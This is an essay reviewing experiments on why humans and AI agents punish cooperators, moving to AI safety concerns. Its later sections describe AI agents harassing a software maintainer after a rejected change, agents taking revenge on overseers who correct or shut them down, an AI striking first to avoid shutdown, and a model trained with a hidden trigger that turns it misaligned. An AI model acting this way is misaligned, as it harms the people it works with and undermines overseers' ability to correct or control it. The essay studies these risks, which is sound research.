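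Researchers still disagree about whether revenge or inequality matters more as a motive. Marczyk (2017) argues in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* that the experiments supporting inequality as the motive had important confounds. But Claessens and colleagues found that only 11 of their 2,010 participants exactly matched the pattern for revenge, while 129 fined only when a theft left them with less than the thief.

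Part of this disagreement probably comes from how participants were classified. To match the revenge pattern, a participant had to fine all five times that they lost money, including once when a computer had chosen the theft. To match the pattern for not wanting to be behind, they had to fine only once, when the thief ended up richer. A vengeful person who got angry enough to pay for a fine only in that case would be classified as disliking inequality. The two motives may be less distinct in practice than in the table of predictions, because losing money may hurt more when the person who took it ends up ahead.

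These experiments are only indirectly relevant to the punishment of cooperators. Their targets had stolen, refused a free gift or done nothing. Doing nothing is harmless but not generous, and the participants hadn't made contributions that could look stingy beside someone else's, so the experiments can't test do-gooder derogation. They can't test pre-emptive retaliation either, because the target couldn't fine anyone.

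The finding on revenge probably applies best here. D also loses money when someone fines him, and the American results suggest that some people will pay to impose a loss in return even when they gain no relative advantage. The finding on inequality fits fines on free riders, who are usually the richest members of a group, better than fines on someone like A.

### Reprimands that cost nothing

In a 2003 experiment, Masclet and others compared fines with free reprimands. Low contributors fined high contributors but didn't reprimand them. Players reprimanded members who contributed less than they did, and this raised contributions, though the effect faded over time. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that people who punish cooperators want to reduce the cooperators' earnings, not change their behaviour.

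This is evidence against prodding and conformity as motives, because players who wanted generous members to give more, or to behave like everyone else, could easily have told them so by expressing disapproval. It is weaker evidence against moral threat, because a free rider may dislike A but be unable to claim that he disapproves of a 20-token contribution. In the experiments on moral rebels and vegetarians, people could call do-gooders self-righteous or rate them as less likeable, which is easier to justify. A fairer test would offer players both a fine and a range of messages, including some that question the target's motives.

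The experiment can't separate revenge, spite and pre-emptive retaliation, because all three fit the result. Revenge and spite require some real loss to the target. Players who can only disapprove of one another also have much less to fear, and so less reason to retaliate pre-emptively.

Raihani and Bshary point out that the fines in this experiment removed a percentage of the target's earnings. As in the Prague experiment with groups of twelve, the fines therefore did the least damage to the most generous members, who earned the least. Some players still fined people like A, which suggests they weren't just looking for the most harm per token.

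Other evidence suggests that some antisocial punishers don't care much about what their targets contributed. Sylwester and colleagues cite an experiment by Page, Putterman and Garcia in which players had to pay to learn what others had contributed. Free riders, who impose most antisocial fines, were less willing to pay than cooperators. They would need this information to punish people for being generous, but not to fine people out of spite. But some free riders may have avoided the information because they didn't want to feel shown up.

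### Who punishes, and what they feel

The motive would be easier to identify if antisocial punishers were a distinct kind of person. Weber and colleagues tested this by measuring how cooperative people were before giving them a chance to punish. Participants filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. The researchers called those who would give more when others gave more "conditional cooperators", and those who would always give nothing "free riders". Using the table avoids mistaking a pessimist, who gives nothing because he expects others to give nothing, for a selfish person.

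Participants then formed new groups for a single round with fines. In the second of two experiments, with 272 students, a random draw set each participant's impact ratio at either 3 or 1, and participants learned their ratio only after everyone had contributed. The ratio therefore couldn't have affected fines by changing how much people contributed.

| Share who fined | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
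|---|---|---|
| A lower contributor, ratio of 3 | 60% | 71% |
| A lower contributor, one for one | 29% | 39% |
| An equal or higher contributor, ratio of 3 | 10% | 19% |
| An equal or higher contributor, one for one | 8% | 3% |

None of the differences between selfish and cooperative people is statistically significant. Weber and colleagues conclude that selfish people are as willing as cooperative ones to pay to punish free riding. A fine is therefore weak evidence of whether the punisher is generally cooperative.

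The fall from 19% to 3% among free riders looks like what Falk and colleagues found in Zurich, where defectors stopped fining cooperators when the ratio was 1. However, those percentages represent about six people in one condition and one in the other. In the first experiment, where the ratio was 2, no free rider fined anyone who had contributed as much as they had or more.

Participants also rated how strongly they felt each of thirteen emotions towards every group member. Those who reported more anger spent more on fines (a correlation of 0.45 in the first experiment). In that experiment, free riders who felt more envy and jealousy also spent more, but this link was weak and not significant among conditional cooperators. In their supplement, Weber and colleagues interpret this as a sign that free riders also punish to reduce differences in earnings.

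The second experiment makes that interpretation doubtful. Free riders' envy and jealousy had almost no relation to their spending when fines could change the payoff gap (correlations of 0.11 and 0.01), but the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45 when fines couldn't change it. If free riders had been punishing to reduce the gap, we would expect the reverse. Perhaps envious people want to hurt the person they envy, whether or not it helps them catch up.

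The emotion ratings also provide a direct check for resentment of generous people. In the first experiment, free riders were significantly angrier than conditional cooperators at members who had contributed more than they had. The supplement suggests that the free riders might have expected these members to punish them. But the difference arose because conditional cooperators felt less angry the more generous someone was, while free riders' anger hardly changed. It was also slightly larger in groups without fines, where nobody had punishment to fear, though that estimate is too imprecise to be significant. The second experiment found no significant difference in either condition.

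Moral threat predicts that free riders become angrier as other members become more generous. On average they didn't, though a few may have. Participants also rated their emotions after choosing their fines, so some may have reported anger to justify a fine, or felt less anger because they had already punished someone.

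## What the sanctions of AI agents show so far

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can play the same games as people. An experimenter describes each round in words and reads the model's fines from its reply. Nobody knows whether a model feels anything when it fines another player, but it can have a motive in a narrower sense if its fines depend consistently on certain conditions. A vengeful model, for instance, would fine more after others had fined it, target the players who probably did it, and keep doing so when the experimenter reworded the rules.

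A pattern like this could have several origins:

- Imitated text. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many stories about people getting even.
- A default response to a familiar game. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on public goods games, so a model may recognise the game and produce the kind of number that usually goes with it.
- The goal in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. A model may fine people because the prompt tells it to maximise its score and fining looks like a way to do that.
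- A preference learned in training. Developers train models further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, and this may leave a general tendency to punish or to forgive.

Knowing where a motive comes from helps predict what a model will do elsewhere. A motive that comes from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes, a default response should disappear when the experimenter disguises the game, and a learned preference should survive both. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguised a public goods game as a community project in which neighbours invest. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost exactly as much as before (18.8 tokens out of 20). OpenAI's o1-mini contributed next to nothing in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%. The wording seems to matter a good deal for o1-mini and hardly at all for Llama, though the disguised version ran only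 once for each model.

Many experimenters also ask models to explain their choices. These explanations are weaker evidence than changes in behaviour, because a model can write a plausible reason for a fine whether or not that reason affected its decision. In one round of the same study, an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about contributing all 20 tokens but then contributed 10. Asking for reasons can also change the choice. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether to put 100 points into a shared pot. It did so in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning.

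If a model writes that it fined player A to protect the group, a sensible test is to change the game so that the fine can't protect anyone and see whether the model still fines A. This is easier with models than with people because an experimenter can start a fresh copy of the model for each condition and run each condition a hundred times.

### Six models in the 16-city game

Teo (2026) came closest to testing whether models punish cooperators, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The players were copies of Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Groups of four copies played by the rules of the 16-city study.

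The table shows the targeting slope (positive if high contributors are punished more heavily) and the retaliation correlation for each size. The last two columns give average contributions in the final round.

| Parameters | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round one | Retaliation correlation | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
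| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 8.01 | 7.50 |

The Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to members who contributed more. Teo likens this to the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found, but it is more extreme, since Andrews found that punishment did not rise with contributions in any of the 16 cities. The largest Qwen model behaved more like people and mostly fined low contributors.

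Revenge explains these fines poorly. Copies that had received heavy fines in one round didn't impose noticeably more in the next. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors were also punished more in round one, before there were any earlier fines to avenge.

The 7-billion-parameter model fits less well. It fined mainly low contributors in round one and shifted to high contributors only later, when blind revenge would start. But it also has the most negative retaliation correlation, meaning the copies that received the most punishment punished slightly less afterwards. Either something else changed after round one, or the round-one figure is noisy.

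A simpler reason for the low retaliation correlations is that the punishment-stage prompt, which Teo prints, lists what each member contributed in the current round but doesn't mention earlier fines. A copy that lost 9 tokens in round one would have no record of this when it chose its fines in round two. So revenge can hardly have caused these fines, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the models would take revenge if they knew someone had fined them.

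The same prompt makes pre-emptive retaliation unlikely, because it doesn't include the fact that other members can impose fines too. Inequality aversion and competition for rank don't fit either, since high contributors are the poorest members. The remaining explanations are resentment of generous members, objection to unusual ones, and misunderstanding. Teo suggests that the models fine the most conspicuous contributor by reflex.

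Misunderstanding seems the best guess for why the smaller models, at least, punish cooperators. The punishment prompt, as printed, doesn't explain that tokens in the pot benefit everyone. A model could be giving more points for larger numbers, such as 7 points to a member who put in 14 tokens and 4 points to one who put in 8. An experimenter could check this by listing how many tokens each member kept instead of how many they put in. A model that punishes generosity should still fine the high contributors, while one that matches numbers should switch to fining the free riders, because they kept the most.

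Other results suggest that the smaller models' choices depended little on what the other players did. Teo told models what the others would contribute and asked for their own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added between 0.12 and 0.23 tokens. The largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70, about as much as people who cooperate when others do. But even the largest model almost always maintained its contribution when the prompt announced the last round, in which people typically cut back. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a response that suits the general type of game and keep to it. The fines may be a default response of the same kind.

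Fines also failed to raise contributions. At every model size, final-round contributions were lower with fines than without them, whereas in the human data that Teo uses for comparison they were about 12 tokens higher with fines. Fining high contributors probably isn't the main reason, because the largest drop was in the 3-billion-parameter model, which didn't target them at all.

The slopes are fragile. Teo gives no margins of error for them and reports that they changed substantially when the prompt called a fine a "fee", a "deduction", "points" or "punishment", although the payoffs were the same. A pattern that depends on the label is hardly a motive in the sense used here. Also, the program that read the models' replies recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes and correlations, but even if the failures were random, missing a fifth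 of all fines would make the slope a fifth too small. Finally, all six models belong to one family that was almost two years old at the time of the study.

### Models that punish unfairness

Other experiments show that models will pay to punish, but the only players they could punish in those games had treated someone badly or fairly, not generously.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 AI agents, using two models from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek. Each agent received a description of one human participant, including age, gender and psychological test scores. It then watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favour. The agent had 10 points of its own and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings.

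The models punished much more often than people. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment rate jumped to a high level as soon as the split reached 16–14 and stayed there. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, even punished more when punishing cost more.

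One of the best tests for spite is harder to use on models. Defectors in Zurich stopped fining cooperators when each unit they spent took only one unit from the target, but a model that gives little weight to cost might continue. Its fines would then look like revenge or resentment, even though it had only ignored the cost stated in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also asked the agents to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, and found that asking made them punish more. They conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide. A simpler explanation is that the question draws attention to the unfairness, and that a model that has just rated a split as very unpleasant will tend to act consistently with that rating. In a control test, people punished less after a maths question than after the emotion question, but Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison for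 the agents.

The splits never favoured the recipient, so the experiment can't show how the models would treat a generous divider. Adding a 14–16 split would be an easy way to test whether a model punishes only selfish dividers or anyone who divides unequally.

Li and Shirado tested whether models punish more when they are the victim. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In the other, the model was a bystander when one player took points from another. In both games, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials. The second model in each pair is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

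| Model | Punished a partner who gave it nothing | Punished someone who took from a third player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

None of these models punished more on its own behalf than on someone else's, and GPT-4o punished far more for someone else. A vengeful player should punish more on its own behalf. However, the model's partner had only withheld a gift, while the offender against someone else had taken something, and a model may punish taking more harshly whoever the victim is. Nobody had fined the models beforehand, so these results concern revenge for a loss, not for a fine.

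### Looking for fines on high contributors

Two experiments let models fine any member of a group, so some of the fines could have hit cooperators.

In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed fines and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens, and each token they spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. In the human experiment that inspired it, people imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward. The models rewarded more often than they punished, and their punishments per reward ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini.

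Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report how much the targets of these punishments had contributed. One case in their appendix may be antisocial punishment. An o1-mini agent contributed 10 of its 20 tokens in round one and ended the round with a loss of about 11 tokens. Under the payoff rules, the others must have assigned it at least eight punishment points. That is harsh for an agent that gave half, but whether it was antisocial depends on how much the punishers gave.

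The agent moved to the group without fines and contributed nothing there. It could have stayed and fined someone in round two, but the experimenters changed the labels each round, so it would have had to guess whom to blame. It said that fines had made the first group unprofitable, and in this case its behaviour matches that explanation.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort all the agents' explanations into 15 categories. Among the more cooperative models, about 31% of the explanations for fines and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. But the analysis could easily have missed revenge and the desire to come out ahead, because neither had its own category. The closest was a general category for emotions such as frustration.

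Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in the same group for ten rounds. Unlike Teo's punishment prompt, theirs included the history of fines, which made revenge possible. They also told each model that its sole objective was to maximise its own score, so a fine might reflect that instruction rather than a lasting tendency in the model.

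In some groups, each player could send the others one word before contributing. This raised contributions from 48% to 71% of available tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. If they are right, this would be the clearest case yet of models fining cooperators.

Judging by their earnings, players seem to have punished each other a lot. If everyone in a group contributed 48% of their tokens and nobody was fined, each player would earn about 258 tokens over ten rounds. At 71%, each would earn about 285. Actual earnings were lower than these figures by about 73 tokens per player without messages and 158 with them, so fines seem to have destroyed roughly twice as much when players could talk.

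But the main results don't show who received the fines. Players may have fined people who promised to cooperate and then gave little, which would be ordinary punishment of free riders. The one fine the paper describes in detail went to the lowest contributor. The earnings are also uncertain. In another version of the game, where the pot was multiplied by four, everyone contributed everything and earned 480 tokens. The paper calls this optimal, but the stated rules would give 800 over ten rounds.

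Another part of the experiment suggests a way to test for fear. Before the main game, some agents played simpler games in which defection usually paid, and another model wrote lessons for them based on the results. One agent cited these lessons to justify "preemptive defection from Round 1". When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with bland advice, average earnings rose from 153.6 to 251.1, and pessimistic reasoning of this kind fell from 62% of explanations to under 5%. The agent was withholding its contribution, not fining anyone, but experimenters could use the same method to study fines. They could tell some copies of an agent that high contributors usually fine agents like them, then see whether those copies fine high contributors before being fined themselves.

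### When agents write the rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, studied whether agents would choose to have punishment at all. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, played a public goods game, a trading game or a resource-gathering game. They started without rules and could propose and vote on new ones every ten turns. The researchers ran each game ten times.

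None of the 30 resulting rulebooks told members to pay to punish one another. All but one included penalties for a central authority to impose, such as reducing the share of anyone who gave too little. The games had no such authority, so these penalties could not be enforced. The researchers also used an automated search that repeatedly revised a set of rules to improve the group's results. For the public goods game, it produced an instruction to contribute all 10 tokens every round and spend one token punishing anyone who hadn't.

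Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups that govern themselves are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 30 runs, because the trading game had no option to fine anyone, and in the public goods game members could already fine each other without a rule. A model asked to amend a constitution may also write about authorities and penalties because constitutions usually include them. Like the human groups that voted in the experiment by Ertan and colleagues, the agents never allowed fines on above-average contributors, but the agents also didn't authorise members to fine free riders.

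The public goods game also gave agents an unusually good reason to fine cooperators, because an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. Contributing more than others made a player poorer, so an agent near the bottom could survive by fining a generous player into last place. Competition for rank therefore had far higher stakes than in the standard game.

The agents seem to have punished each other very little. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero for every run of the public goods game, and their appendix defines this score as the share of tokens spent on punishment. Their main text instead defines it as free riding within teams, which is unlikely to have been zero in every run. The true share spent on punishment was probably a little above zero. In one run without rules, the overall score is 0.007 lower than their formula gives with no conflict, which implies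 that about 3.5% of the tokens went on fines. They don't report who was fined. They also warned the agents in the prompt that punishment was costly and told them to use it strategically, so the agents' restraint may come from the prompt and not from any dislike of harming others.

None of these experiments was designed to test why a model would fine a cooperator, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that ran 25 models through 38 games, but it measures cooperation rather than punishment. The older results don't show a consistent trend that could be used to predict how newer models would behave. Targeting went up and down as the Qwen models got larger, and reasoning made models from OpenAI and Google less willing to punish on behalf of a third player but made DeepSeek's more willing.

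### An attack on a software maintainer

Outside the laboratory, AI agents deal with people who maintain free software. Like cooperators, maintainers work on something others can use without contributing.

Suppose a model is asked to get a change into a software project, and it creates fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The simplest explanation would be that the maintainer is in the way. Maintainers decide what code enters a project, so pressuring one can help the model finish its task. This explanation doesn't require revenge, envy or resentment.

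An experimenter could test for spite by giving the model a harmless way to finish the task. If the model attacks only to remove an obstacle, it should take that option, whereas spite should sometimes lead it to attack anyway.

One real incident looks more like revenge. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, after he rejected the agent's code. The timing fits retaliation, although rejecting code is not the same as fining someone. Do-gooder derogation fits less well, because the trigger was the rejection and not the maintainer's good conduct.

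Even here, the agent may only have been trying to remove an obstacle, since public criticism can push a maintainer to reconsider. It may also have imitated the angry posts that people write after a rejection, or followed instructions from its operator. A single incident can't separate these causes, but a controlled version could. The experimenter would make the rejection final and tell the agent so. Attacking the maintainer could then no longer help get the code accepted, but a vengeful agent would have as much reason to do it as before.

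## Which motive would most worry a safety researcher

A fine in a public goods game costs its target a few dollars. An AI agent that manages money or runs computer systems could do far more damage for the same reasons, so a safety researcher would want to know which of the four hostile or defensive motives is the most dangerous to find in an agent. Six questions help to compare them:

- Does the motive stop when its trigger is gone?
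- Do information or assurances remove it?
- Does it grow with the agent's power? If so, tests on today's agents understate the danger from later ones.
- Can a deal satisfy it?
- Would ordinary tests reveal it? Developers mostly test one model at a time, in situations they have thought of.
- Whom does it harm? Harm to overseers and well-behaved agents is especially bad, because they keep the others in check.

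The table gives a rough answer for each motive, argued from how the motive works, with some support from human experiments. Nobody has measured all this in AI agents.

| | Spite | Revenge | Pre-emptive retaliation | Do-gooder derogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without its trigger? | Needs no trigger | Often stops once the agent has hit back | Yes | Yes, if nobody compares the agents |
| Does information or assurance remove it? | No | Only if it changes who seems to blame | Yes, if the agent believes it | Partly |
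| Grows with power? | Yes, harm gets cheaper | Yes, hitting back gets safer | Up to a point | If the agent gains influence over ratings |
| Can a deal satisfy it? | Only a lopsided one | Often, with compensation | Yes, if both sides can trust it | Often, if pay doesn't depend on rank |
| Do ordinary tests reveal it? | If they offer a chance to do harm | If they punish the agent first | If they threaten the agent | If they include better-behaved rivals |
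| Whom does it harm? | Anyone | Punishers, perhaps overseers | Anyone who seems threatening, perhaps overseers | The best-behaved agents |

### Spite makes peace worth less

Fights usually end when both sides are losing too much. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as a gain, so it loses less from the same fight. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that this could make destructive conflicts between AI systems more likely. They call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. That definition includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups, so part of their argument also applies to revenge.

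A small example shows how spite gets in the way of a deal. Suppose D and A are AI agents in dispute over 100 units. If they fight, they destroy 40 units, and each has an even chance of winning the other 60. Fighting therefore gives each of them 30 on average, and an agent that cares only about its own payoff will accept any share of 30 or more. If D also subtracts s times A's payoff from his own, he accepts a share d only if

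d − s(100 − d) ≥ 30 − 30s, which means d ≥ (30 + 70s)/(1 + s).

| D's spite (s) | Smallest share D accepts | Range of possible deals, only D spiteful | Range of possible deals, both equally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 units wide | 40 units wide |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 units wide | 13.3 units wide |
| 1 | 50 | 20 units wide | Only an even split |

Spite rules out every deal in this example only if the product of the two agents' values of s is greater than 1. But even when a deal is possible, spite makes mutual gains less attractive. An even split leaves each agent 20 units better off than fighting, but D values that at only 20 − 20s. Spite also narrows the range of deals both sides will accept, which makes it easier for one side to demand more than the other will accept.

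The more powerful an agent is, the less spite it needs before harming others is worthwhile to it. At the usual impact ratio of 3, an agent with one opponent needs an s above 0.33. If it can do 1,000 units of damage for every unit it gives up, the threshold falls to 0.001, which no laboratory game would detect.

Macé and colleagues also expect preferences to last longer than an agent's other features, because agents tend to protect what they want. Reducing spite might therefore help even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it similarly says it would rather have a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people than one that is malicious.

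The main objection is that human spite often fades when harming others brings no advantage, as it did among the defectors in Zurich. Macé and colleagues themselves consider a general wish to do others great harm rare in humans. If AI spite is similar, developers could prevent much of it by not rewarding agents for doing better than others.

It is unclear how rare spite is. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran a version of the first-strike game with 140 students in China. When only one player could strike, 23 of 71 paid 10 coins to take 100 from a harmless partner, compared with 1 of 26 in the experiment by Simunovic and colleagues. The instructions described the button as a way to protect one's own coins, so caution or confusion may explain some of this. The attackers also ended up 90 coins ahead, so the result doesn't show whether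 people act out of spite when harming others brings no advantage.

### How training on rank might produce spite

Suppose an agent in a training game is about to score 58 points and its rival 60. The agent can give up 1 point to take 5 from the rival, and win 57 to 55. Doing so lowers its reward if the developers reward points, but raises it if they reward winning. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld points out that any tournament with prizes for rank creates this incentive to hurt rivals. The incentive weakens as more players enter, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival, but it remains strong if only two players have a realistic chance of winning.

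So far this is arithmetic. The next step, that an agent rewarded for beating rivals would come to want their losses even where nobody keeps score, is still an argument. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider it plausible that competitive training could select for spite and vengefulness, as evolution may have done in humans. But they list as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. (Their report has dozens of contributors, who don't all endorse every claim in it.)

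Researchers have begun to test this step. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff investigated whether training on games where one player's gain is always another's loss makes models spiteful in general, but they had not yet published the results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related experiment in which standard reinforcement learning among several agents turned cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. This is evidence that such training makes models selfish. A spiteful model would also hurt others at a loss to itself.

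Macé and colleagues describe other routes to spite. Opponents may give in to an agent that seems willing to suffer to hurt them, so training could reward spite as a kind of threat. A model might also copy spite from people, or pick it up by accident when it generalises from its training. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have stable preferences about how to spend their time, and nobody seems to have trained these preferences on purpose.

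The problem with rank at least has an easy remedy. Oesterheld suggests splitting the agents into two groups, letting each agent play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. Harming an opponent then can't improve an agent's rank. However, each agent meets about half as many opponents, so its score is less reliable.

Macé and colleagues mention that reducing spite in general could have a drawback, because others might offer a well-meaning AI worse deals if they no longer feared its spite. They expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not be able to tell how spiteful an AI is.

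### Revenge against the people who correct an agent

The best argument against ranking revenge worst is that it can do some good. An agent known to retaliate is a poor target for exploitation, and it has no grievance against anyone who leaves it alone. It may also stop once it has returned the harm it received, since most of the retaliation in Nikiforakis's experiment matched exactly the number of points the punisher had imposed. Hammond and colleagues agree that cooperation often depends on someone's willingness to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness a "crude instrument" for this and would prefer punishments that avoid unnecessary damage.

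The danger depends on whom an AI agent blames. Developers retrain models, overrule them, restrict their access and shut them down. A vengeful agent that saw these steps as punishment would have a grievance against the people responsible for its safety, and each correction would add to it. This argument assumes that the agent is vengeful and that it regards correction as a wrong. Humans often regard correction that way. In the experiment by Twardawski and colleagues, the thieves mostly denied having done anything wrong.

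The evidence for AI agents is only suggestive. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing what to post on online forums. After one of their posts was removed, they picked harmful content 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. The gap could reflect defiance, but it would also appear if every agent stuck to its habits, because agents that often post harmful content also have more of it removed. The agents also didn't aim these posts at whoever had removed the earlier ones.

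A model is probably more likely to learn revenge from people than general spite. Macé and colleagues describe the wish to punish wrongdoing as ubiquitous in humans, and cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others suggesting that people seldom take revenge as a deterrent. People adjust the severity of revenge to the original offence more than to what would prevent another.

Some people also want unlimited punishment. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey item is far from acting on it, but this is still the strongest reason to think that revenge by a very powerful agent could be as bad as spite, since the target can never undo what they did and the avenger may never consider the punishment enough.

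Training could make revenge harsher than developers intend without giving any sign of it. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by punishing forever. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody punishes, so these agents earn the same reward as agents that would punish once and then forgive. Training therefore doesn't favour the milder agents, and ordinary tests won't distinguish the two kinds. If an agent in real use defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance of at least one accident in 100 rounds is about 63%, and one is enough to end cooperation permanently.

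Developers can't solve this by removing every tendency to punish, because an agent that never punishes can't deter anyone. Macé and colleagues want agents that punish to prevent bad behaviour, not to hurt the offender, but they concede that researchers still need good tests to tell these motives apart. One such test, from the experiments on people, is whether the agent still punishes when it will never meet the offender again and nobody else will find out.

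### Fear in an agent with good values

Pre-emptive retaliation doesn't require ill will. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game between human authorities and a highly capable AI in which both peace and mutual attack are stable. If the authorities expect the AI to seize control, their best move is to shut it down first. If the AI expects them to do that, it has more reason to seize control. An AI that only wants to help people could reason the same way, because it can't help anyone after being shut down. Good values alone therefore don't prevent a first strike, which is the strongest case for ranking fear as the most worrying motive.

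Language models attack first in games of this kind. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had two copies of a model choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, without telling them how many rounds there would be. The game ended as soon as either copy attacked. He used four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran 80 games in each version of the game.

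| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Two agents who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, nearly all the attacks came in the first round. The models often gave precaution as their reason, but the best outcome for a model was to attack an opponent that did nothing, so a greedy agent would have attacked as well. Removing one agent's ability to attack, as Simunovic and colleagues did with people, would show whether the other attacks out of fear or greed.

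The difference matters because reassurance helps only when the motive is fear. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. If they are right, convincing the AI that people are peaceful won't help, because it would still do better by attacking. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides have more to lose from a conflict. In the game with two stable outcomes, by contrast, believable assurances are enough.

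Some human evidence suggests that frightened people prefer defence to attack. Liu, Song and Li had participants play a second game with an extra button that cost both players 10 coins and prevented any attack. Among those who faced a partner able to strike, the share who attacked fell from 57% to 13%, and 46% chose the defensive button. Everyone played this version second, so experience may account for part of the fall.

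Another remedy is to make first strikes less likely to work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the logic for nuclear weapons. Suppose a strike costs c and succeeds with probability π. Success is worth V, while failure brings retaliation that costs R. The strike pays only if

V > [c + (1 − π)R]/π.

With c = 1 and R = 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 12. At a 50% chance, the prize must be worth more than 102. Two countries can both gain from this kind of protection, but a safety researcher would hardly want to give an AI the ability to retaliate against an attempt to shut it down. It would be better to protect only the human side, for instance with backups and with controls in several places, and to reduce the AI's fear in other ways. A pause that developers can reverse should frighten an agent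 less than permanent deletion.

Fear is most dangerous in an agent of intermediate power, which could win by striking now but might lose by waiting. A very weak agent can't disarm anyone, and an agent that nobody can harm has nothing to pre-empt.

Even then, the case for striking first is often weaker than it looks because, as *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) points out, an agent may not know who else could act. If there is a 50% chance that an unseen agent will act, an argument based only on the known opponent can't establish that striking first is best, unless every alternative would certainly destroy the agent. The same objection applies to arguments for cooperating, so it gives an agent reason to doubt its plan but no reason to trust anyone.

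Training might produce this motive if agents repeatedly play games that reward whoever moves first, or if they learn from examples in which waiting ends badly. Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment is limited evidence for the second possibility, because its pessimistic lessons led agents to withhold contributions but not to attack.

Tests without a threat would miss an agent that strikes only when threatened, and such conditional behaviour can be hard to detect. Qureshi describes an experiment by Owain Evans in which researchers trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food. The model behaved normally except when a prompt mentioned the sea, which made it misaligned. A word is a much simpler trigger than a threat, but testers who don't know the trigger face the same difficulty in both cases.

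### Pulling down the best agents

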